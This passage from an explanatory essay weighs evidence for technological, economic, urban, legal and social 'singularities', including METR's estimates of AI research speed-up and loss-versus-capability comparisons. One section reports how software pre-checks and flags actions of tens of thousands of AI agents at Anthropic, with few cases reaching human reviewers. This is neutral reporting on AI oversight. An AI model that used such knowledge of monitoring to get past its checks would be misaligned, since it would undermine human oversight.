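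METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over the period since October 2025, so it doesn't show how the speed of progress changed within that period. A steady speed of 1.9 times the old one would give this average, but so would a speed that rose evenly from 1 to 2.8 times the old one.

Anthropic's unreleased models add a little evidence against a one-off jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that a single jump when the Claude model Mythos arrived, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from the public models alone. The newer internal models don't fit that explanation, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This increase hardly affects the other three columns, because both figures lie well within METR's margin of error.

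A change of pace can also come from a new technique. *METR Time Horizons* reports an earlier case, in which the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubled every seven months before 2024 and about every three and a half months from then on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem step by step. Because reasoning was one invention, it could have produced a one-time increase in pace.

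The speed-up of 2024 and the one that METR found at Anthropic come from different measures, so they can't be combined to conclude that the pace of progress has doubled twice. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it was.

Several more measurements on one index could distinguish the patterns. If each measured interval had the same margin of error as METR's own estimate, the third gain would not be enough, because an expected four months could be measured as anything from under three to about six. By the fifth gain, the expected times of 12, 6, 2.4 and 0.75 months are far enough apart to distinguish even with that margin of error.

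The tests would also have to stay hard enough to show a model's limit. METR once estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a programmer twelve hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. METR's own researchers have since raised the problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most such tests also use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that AI progress may not have accelerated as much on other work.

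Even a long series of measurements could mislead if they tracked the wrong thing. Pachocki proposes tracking loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text after its initial training. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, replies in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's capabilities index.

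| Model | Loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss barely changed while ability rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but only the third-best score. Loss alone therefore doesn't show the acceleration that followed reasoning models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how OpenAI measured loss.

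Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects improvements in loss to shrink as models approach it, while each small improvement brings a larger leap in ability. The loss curve could therefore flatten during an intelligence explosion.

The labels in the table describe growth in whichever index people choose. If every extra point multiplied some underlying ability by a fixed factor, then after a permanent step up in points per year, that ability would grow exponentially at a new, faster rate. In the exponential column, it would grow faster than exponentially. In the hyperbolic column, it would still reach infinity at month 24, so only the finite date does not depend on this choice of scale.

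### Nordhaus's tests and the American economy

Altman's feedback loops should eventually affect the whole economy, which AI benchmarks don't measure. The economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to check for such an effect in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines an economic singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy at an ever faster pace.

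The outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they are poor substitutes, cheaper computing soon brings little further benefit, because the economy still needs people for the rest of the work. If they are good substitutes, companies keep replacing workers with machines, and a growing share of national income goes to the owners of capital.

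A simplified calculation shows why that would speed up growth. Economists estimate growth by weighting the growth of capital and labour by their shares of income. If capital grows by 5% a year and labour by 1%, together they add 2.6% a year to output when capital receives 40% of income, and 4.6% when it receives 90%. Faster growth in output can then pay for faster growth in capital, which labour no longer holds back.

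Nordhaus turned this reasoning into several tests. One is whether productivity growth is speeding up, and he found that it was not. Two others are whether capital's share of income is rising and whether computers and software make up a growing share of all capital. Both shares were rising, but slowly. If the trends continued, they would take about a century to reach the levels his model associates with a singularity, so he concluded that it was not near.

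Over the long run, American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year, doubling about every 35 years. An economic singularity would require the growth rate to climb well above 2% and keep rising.

The long decline in labour's share of American income is more consistent with the start of a singularity. Nordhaus's model predicts a falling share, but the share can fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between companies. Labour's share would also have to fall much further before capital could drive growth almost alone.

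Growth in total output can be a misleading sign during an AI boom. Building a data centre adds to output straight away, whether or not its machines ever make anyone more productive.

Nordhaus's results count against an economic singularity that was already visible when he wrote, but tests of the whole economy can miss a singularity's early stages. A fast-growing sector that starts small, as in Hanson's model, barely affects the total for a long time, so the sector's own growth is a more sensitive sign. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

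Todd points out that this could happen without any company accelerating. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, and the rate eventually levels off near tenfold. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew much faster than either company ever had, this explanation would fail.

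### What the evidence says about each definition

Of the meanings of "singularity", accelerating change has the best evidence. AI progress has sped up on several measures, and at Anthropic it probably did so again after October 2025. But this meaning does little to support Altman's and Musk's claims, because technology had been accelerating for centuries before they made them. An exponential curve also has no special point at which a singularity could begin.

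There is partial support for an intelligence explosion. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but nobody has shown that this feedback is strong enough, with an exponent above 1, to keep progress accelerating. METR found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop progress within twelve months, which is some evidence against Thorstad's objections. However, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and a year is a short time for ideas to become harder to find.

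If a singularity means the arrival of superintelligence, the evidence contradicts the claim that one has begun. AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for generations, and it may already exceed the best humans in such fields, but a superintelligence would have to exceed them in almost all intellectual work. Even in Anthropic's own research, where access and attention both favour AI, people still supervise all the work that Claude leads. METR found that AI had not yet independently carried out any major, high-impact model-training task.

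The record on prediction is mixed. One forecaster whom Mowshowitz cites had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. His uncertainty resembles Vinge's mild claim that progress will become less understandable. But Mowshowitz finds the pace only several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that forecasters published in 2025. Good forecasts like this are evidence that people haven't yet crossed a prediction horizon. They don't test Vinge's strong claim, which concerns what happens after superhuman minds arrive.

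At least one company shows signs of a new way of organising work. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Software checked all their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about fifty of the most serious cases. Machines therefore do most of the supervising of machines. This could be an early form of a new level of control, or it could remain a specialised way of running software projects. Historians would need to see whether it spread and replaced older arrangements before calling it a break in civilisation.

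Some versions of the claim cannot be tested. No measurement could show infinite progress, because every measurement gives a finite number, although a forecast of infinite progress on a particular date is wrong if the date passes uneventfully. Musk's declarations and Altman's podcast remark are untestable because neither man explained what he meant. Altman could make his claim testable by predicting, for example, that each of the next three equal gains on a fixed set of tasks will take less time than the one before, with no increase in staff or computing power. If the intervals stayed the same or grew longer, he would have been wrong about the takeoff.

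## Whether law, cities and other institutions can have a singularity

Altman and Musk were talking about machines, but other writers have described singularities in cities, legal systems and whole societies. It is harder to say what the word means there, because an institution has many measurable features and no obvious one to put into a growth formula. Five questions help to show whether a particular use of the word has a definite meaning:

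- What quantity changes?
- What feedback drives the change?
- Where does the system end and the rest of the world begin?
- What limits the change?
- What observation would refute the claim?

Von Foerster's formula for world population was false, but people could find that out because it gave clear answers to most of these questions.

### Cities that must keep innovating

The most exact use of the idea outside technology concerns cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities within the United States, China and Europe. The group, which included the physicist Geoffrey West, fitted one formula to many kinds of data:

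Y = Y₀·N^β

Here N is a city's population and Y is the total amount of something in that city, such as wages, patents or roads. Y₀ is a constant, and the exponent β (beta) sets how fast the total rises with population. A city with twice as many people has twice as much if β is 1, and more than twice as much if β is above 1.

| City total | Country and year | β | Total in a city twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
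| New patents | United States, 2001 | 1.27 | 2.41 times |
| Serious crimes | United States, 2003 | 1.16 | 2.23 times |
| Economic output | China, 2002 | 1.15 | 2.22 times |
| Wages | United States, 2002 | 1.12 | 2.17 times |
| Housing | United States, 1990 | 1.00 | 2.00 times |
| Road surface | Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | 1.78 times |
| Petrol stations | United States, 2001 | 0.77 | 1.71 times |

Large cities need less infrastructure per person because more people share each road and cable. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the extra wages and patents to social contact, which also spreads crime and disease. People also walk faster in larger cities. The exponent is 0.09, so walking speed is about 6% higher in a city with twice the population.

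To get from these comparisons to a singularity, the group assumes that a city spends its resources on keeping its residents and adding new ones. If R is the yearly cost of keeping one person and E is the cost of adding one, then Y = R·N + E·dN/dt. Replacing Y with the first formula and rearranging gives

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)·N^β − (R/E)·N

The first term is the growth equation with β as the feedback exponent, and the second is upkeep. If β is below 1, upkeep eventually uses all the resources and the population settles at a maximum. If β is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, the outcome depends on the city's starting population. Below a threshold of (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)), the city can't cover its upkeep and shrinks. Above the threshold, resources exceed upkeep by a growing margin, and the formula gives an infinite population at a finite date.

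Larger cities reach that date sooner. The next table uses an exponent of 1.2 and sets E/R at 20 years, roughly the time Bettencourt and colleagues allow for a person to grow up and become productive.

| Population, as a multiple of the threshold | Years until the formula gives infinity |
|---|---|
| 2 | 204 |
| 32 | 69 |
| 1,024 | 29 |
| 32,768 | 13 |

No city reaches the singularity, because it runs short of resources first and then stagnates or collapses. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a city can avoid this through a major innovation, which changes the constants in the equation and starts a new growth curve. But because the city is now larger, its next singularity is closer and the next innovation has to come sooner. They estimate that the singularity is about fifty years away for a city of a million people, and they find successively shorter bursts of accelerating growth in the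 history of New York.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend this to a civilisation so well connected that it behaves like one global city. They expect it to collapse once the intervals between innovations become shorter than the time people need to innovate. In their account, the intervals add up to a finite time if β is above 2, but to an infinite time if β is between 1 and 2, so in that range a civilisation that never missed an innovation could last for ever.

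That dividing line holds if every cycle adds the same number of people. If every cycle instead doubles the population, and β is 1.2, each interval is about 13% shorter than the last. With a first interval of fifty years, infinitely many intervals fit into less than four hundred years. Neither pattern follows from the growth equation, because an innovation also changes the constants and could lengthen the next interval.

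### Comparing cities and watching one grow

The city model defines the quantity and the feedback clearly, but it defines where a city ends less clearly. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Most totals, including income, rose roughly in proportion to population wherever the boundaries lay. The exponent for patents was above 1 when the group counted every place with at least 10,000 people, but when they counted only places with at least 50,000, the data were consistent with an exponent of exactly 1. Centres of education and technology such as Cambridge, rather than the biggest cities, had the most patents for their size.

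*Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) describes research in which the exponent for carbon dioxide emissions fell from above 1 to below 1 when the unit of study changed between cities and metropolitan areas. In the growth equation, that change replaces a finite-time singularity with a permanent ceiling. Small errors matter because the exponents are close to 1. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) gives an average of 1.19 for quantities that rise faster than population.

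These studies don't rule out increasing returns. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) later found an exponent of about 1.15 for the economic output of Dutch cities, close to the original figures. But this correlation doesn't show that a city's size causes its higher output. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024) objects that the usual methods don't deal with reverse causality. For instance, high wages may attract people to a city rather than result from its size.

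A more basic problem is that the growth equation describes one city over time, but the exponents come from comparing many cities at one date. A city of one million people might cover 100 square kilometres, and a denser city of four million might cover 200. If each keeps the same density as it grows, its area rises in proportion to its population, which means an exponent of 1. Comparing the two cities would instead give an exponent of 0.5, wrongly suggesting that they become denser as they grow.

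*Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) reports this pattern in real data. In 19 cities, built-up area grew roughly in proportion to population, although some cities switched to a different density. Comparing the same cities at a single date, however, gave exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

They also examined wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. A comparison across cities in 2006 gave an exponent of 1.13, but the average exponent within a city over time was between 4 and 5. The higher figure isn't evidence of an earlier singularity, because wages can rise for many reasons besides population. If wages double while a city grows by 10%, the calculated exponent is about 7. Neither figure isolates the effect of adding people. Swedish data give the original theory more support. *Scaling trajectories of cities* reports that wages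 in Swedish urban areas rose faster than population over time, though the result was not robust for areas with fewer than 75,000 people.

Even if size does cause higher output, the equation also assumes that cities turn spare resources into more residents. Kremer's model of world population failed because of a similar assumption. A city can still grow by attracting migrants, but other places lose those people, so cities can't all have runaway growth this way.

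The escape through innovation makes the model hard to refute, because a supporter can attribute a city's continued growth to innovation and any halt to a lack of it. To avoid this, researchers would have to list and date the major innovations without looking at the population figures, then check whether growth changed at those dates. Bettencourt and colleagues cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as support for accelerating waves of technological change, but people choose the events on lists like his with hindsight.

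### The legal singularity

In law, "singularity" means something quite different. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor and legal technology entrepreneur, coined the term "legal singularity" for a state in which computing has removed almost all uncertainty about what the law requires. In *The Path of the Law*, Alarie (2016) argued that computers would bring this about by transforming legal prediction, as people record much more of the world as data and machines get better at finding patterns in it.

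Alarie developed the idea with Abdi Aidid in their book *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Alschner (2023), in *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, quotes their prediction that "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution". Detailed instructions would replace vague standards. A speed limit, for example, could change with the traffic and the driver's experience. People would no longer need to pay an expert to guess what a court might decide.

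This is the reverse of Vinge's prediction horizon, because anyone could predict with near certainty how a dispute would end. But as with Vinge's horizon, people might not understand the system, even if they knew its answer to every question they asked. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, note that Alarie described the future legal system as "beyond the complete understanding of any person".

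The quantity in this claim is uncertainty, which can't fall below zero. If software gets 10% of legal predictions wrong and the error rate halves every five years, the rate will be about 0.6% after twenty years and will keep falling without ever reaching zero. Nothing becomes infinite and no date stands out. "Almost complete legal certainty" would describe this state more accurately than "singularity".

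It is also unclear what feedback would drive the change. Alarie's two trends come from technology in general, so they could reduce legal uncertainty without any runaway process in the law. Better predictions might attract more users, who would supply more data. But if both sides can predict who will win, they have less reason to go to court, so judges publish fewer new decisions for the software to learn from. The disputes that still reach a judge would tend to be the hardest.

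Aidid and Alarie offer their own software as evidence that prediction works. It predicts with over 90% accuracy how American courts will apply a tax rule called the economic substance doctrine, under which a transaction must do more than save tax. Alschner replies that a machine-learning system gives probabilities, as a human lawyer does, whereas the legal singularity is supposed to bring certainty. Programs that apply fixed logical rules can give answers that are certain, but it is often impossible to write such rules for the messier parts of the law.

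Deakin and Markou object that judges do more than repeat past patterns. They extend old concepts to new facts, and sometimes change the concepts. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, cites the researcher Reuben Binns's related point that one new judgment can overrule a long line of precedents, but one new example barely changes a statistical model trained on thousands of old ones. A programmer could give recent judgments more weight, but this would help only after the court had ruled.

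New facts come from outside the legal system, so it is hard to say where the system ends. Lawyers in 1900 could not have settled every question about aircraft, however well they knew the existing cases. Law could be complete only if legal software could also deal with inventions, customs and political decisions that did not yet exist.

Other critics doubt that complete certainty would be desirable. Weber (2021), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, argues that it would make the legal system more efficient in a narrow sense but undermine the rule of law. According to Markou, Weber values predictable law because it restrains arbitrary power, and general law because it treats people as members of one community. Aidid and Alarie reply that most people can't predict the law now, and that it already treats people differently, for example through varying standards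 of care. Their reply is good on predictability but weaker on general rules, because people who face different outcomes under a shared standard can still argue about what that standard means.

Markou's own objection is that law needs delays. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between two ways of responding to a disappointed expectation. When a weather forecast is wrong, forecasters correct it, but when someone steals, judges keep the rule against theft and treat the theft as a breach of it. Appeals, arguments and written reasons take time, which allows judges to uphold a rule that people break while remaining able to revise a rule that is wrong. Markou calls these delays "structured friction". He expects instant, constantly updated law to lose them, and concludes that it would no longer be law.

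That conclusion depends on how one defines law, and a tenant who needs an answer today may not care about the definition. Aidid and Alarie argue that the present system's uncertainty favours the rich, and Markou accepts that the system is slow, expensive and unequal. But he also argues that automation moves discretion from judges to the people who choose the data, set the thresholds and decide which cases count as exceptions. This argument doesn't depend on a definition of law, since anyone can check whether a person who loses a benefit through an automated decision can find out who set the threshold and challenge it.

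To test the main claim, researchers could use the software to predict rulings on questions no court has decided, and publish the predictions before the judges rule. If errors on routine questions fell for years but errors on new questions did not, the law would be getting easier to look up but no closer to complete.

### The social singularity

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Prague philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the economy, culture and government while the public hardly resists. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. This break could come before the expected machines, which might never arrive.

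His account starts from the idea that people act on what they believe about a situation. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who think superhuman AI is inevitable may invest in it, campaign against it or demand new laws long before anyone builds it.

Beliefs have large effects when people organise around them. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

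Early choices can become hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute between incompatible railway gauges, and later builders had to follow its decision. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models openly, to have similar effects. Countries will also diverge. He suggests that the European Union's welfare systems may soften the effects of job losses, that China's government can control both deployment and public debate, and that the United States relies more on voluntary rules. A social singularity might therefore occur in one region and not in another.

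These mechanisms lead to Jedlička's most original claim, that predicting a technological singularity can prevent it. If the prediction frightens enough people, they may stop the research that would have made it true. He also allows that people may ignore the warnings and the technology may arrive anyway. The prediction could even speed up its arrival, for instance if rival governments each feared coming second.

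Forecasts sometimes defeat themselves. In the late 1990s, many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000 because programs stored years as two digits. Companies and governments repaired their systems, and few serious failures followed. But the example also shows that a forecast can defeat itself without breaking anything in society. Jedlička's argument requires a response strong enough to redirect the development, use or governance of AI, and he doesn't say how strong that is.

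A "crisis" is a dangerous turning point, and a "revolution" replaces one political order with another. "Social singularity" also specifies a cause, the expectation of a technological threshold. But a cause doesn't make something a singularity. A revolution that begins because people expect a famine is still a revolution. "A political crisis over expected AI" would convey most of the same meaning without suggesting a formula or a horizon.

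The term does help to separate two events that Ulam's sentence combined. It is also a reminder to forecasters that people may change course before a trend reaches its predicted end, as von Foerster hoped they would when he proposed controlling the birth rate. But Jedlička doesn't name a quantity, and he admits he has not yet turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure. So a supporter could attribute a slowdown in AI research to public fear, when the real cause might be a shortage of chips or ideas, and could attribute a speed-up to a race driven by expectation.

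He could make the idea testable by saying in advance what would count. One possible test is whether, by a stated year, at least one large economy has passed binding limits on AI research, its legislators have given expected superhuman AI as their main reason, and companies there have cut back projects they had already announced. Protests and speeches alone would not be enough.

### More's brake

Max More argued in 1998 that superintelligences would have to work with slower people and organisations, which is also a general reason to doubt that society could change abruptly. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He therefore expected a "Surge" instead of a singularity.

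Such a brake could limit the gains from faster research. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to reach patients, two for research and eight for trials, approval and manufacturing. A machine that did the research instantly would shorten the process by only two years, or 20%.

But machines might run the organisations too. Companies run entirely by software could negotiate with each other in seconds. Wong and Bartlett make a similar point about their global city. People have limited time and attention for contact with others, but artificial agents could keep increasing their exchanges, which might raise the exponent β. Wong and Bartlett call this effect speculative. There are small signs of such a change inside AI companies. At Anthropic, for example, software already checks the work of tens of thousands of AI agents.

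How much time automation could save depends on how the eight years are spent. If three of them are paperwork and negotiation, automated organisations might remove almost all of that. If another three are spent watching patients for side effects, a faster organisation would not help, though better models of the human body might. The other two might be deliberate delays, such as time for independent experts to object. Here Markou's argument about law supports More's. Some institutions are slow because people want a chance to contest a decision before it takes effect, and removing that chance is a political choice.

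Existing institutions would also have to approve much of their own automation. A legislature would have to let software grant licences, and courts would have to accept contracts that no person had read. The slowness of these institutions would therefore delay their automation, at least at first. After that, More's argument would weaken with each organisation that could act without people.

Economists could test More's claim by measuring the time between the first working version of each new technology and its use by half of the organisations that could benefit from it. He would be right if that time stayed at ten years or more while AI abilities improved rapidly, and wrong if it fell to months in medicine, construction and government as well as in software.

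### Errors in applying the word to institutions

Courts, software companies and farms change at very different rates, and so do countries. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to treat a civilisation as a single thing that moves at a single speed. Marquis and Barthelemy's study of cities shows how misleading a combined figure can be, since the pattern across all cities need not describe the growth of any one. Wong and Bartlett's idea of a global city is open to the same objection. They give good reasons to think that the internet connects distant people, but this does not mean that billions of people share one budget or one growth curve.

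Rapid technological change doesn't by itself imply that institutions will collapse. Law can change more slowly than technology without causing harm, because many new products fit under old rules. Courts don't need a new law of fraud for every new way of sending a message. Where the gap does cause harm, people can respond by hiring more officials, automating their work or banning a product. Anyone predicting a collapse has to show that the problem will grow faster than these responses can.

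People also use "singularity" because it sounds mathematical, without naming a variable. This is unnecessary, because institutions can have singularities in the strict sense. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random and take random amounts of time to decide. The long-run average time from filing a case to getting a decision is

1/(cases the court can decide per year − cases filed per year)

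If a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives 900, each case takes about four days on average. With 990 cases the average is about five weeks, and with 999 it is a year. At 1,000 the formula for this average has no value, and above 1,000 it gives a meaningless negative number. In reality, the backlog grows until someone adds judges, turns cases away or finds a faster procedure. The singularity occurs at a particular workload, so dating it requires a forecast of the workload. A court that reaches it may be in serious trouble, but civilisation can carry on.

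A sentence such as "our institutions are approaching a singularity" has no such variable. It could mean that institutions are overloaded, falling behind technology, or handing control to machines. Each of these claims can be tested once someone specifies the institutions, the measure and the date.

| Testable claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| From 2027 to 2032, people will use AI to file cases in a named country's employment courts faster than the courts can decide them, and the average wait will at least double. | The average wait less than doubles, or it doubles only because the government cut the number of judges. |
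| For each of the next five major AI abilities, the United States, the European Union and China will take longer than they did for the last one to pass binding rules on it. | In any of the three, the delay stays the same or shortens from one ability to the next. |
| By 2035, software will decide most welfare claims in a named country without human review, and officials will be unable to take over the work within a month. | People still review most claims, or officials take over successfully in a planned trial. |

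The claims are independent of each other. The third could come true because officials had dealt with the kind of overload described in the first, for example by using software to decide welfare applications and shorten the queues. The second could be true in Europe and false in China, in which case it would be false as worded and need restating for Europe alone. The third comes closest to the change in organising systems that Heylighen and Shalizi describe, but one country's welfare office would be a small part of that change.
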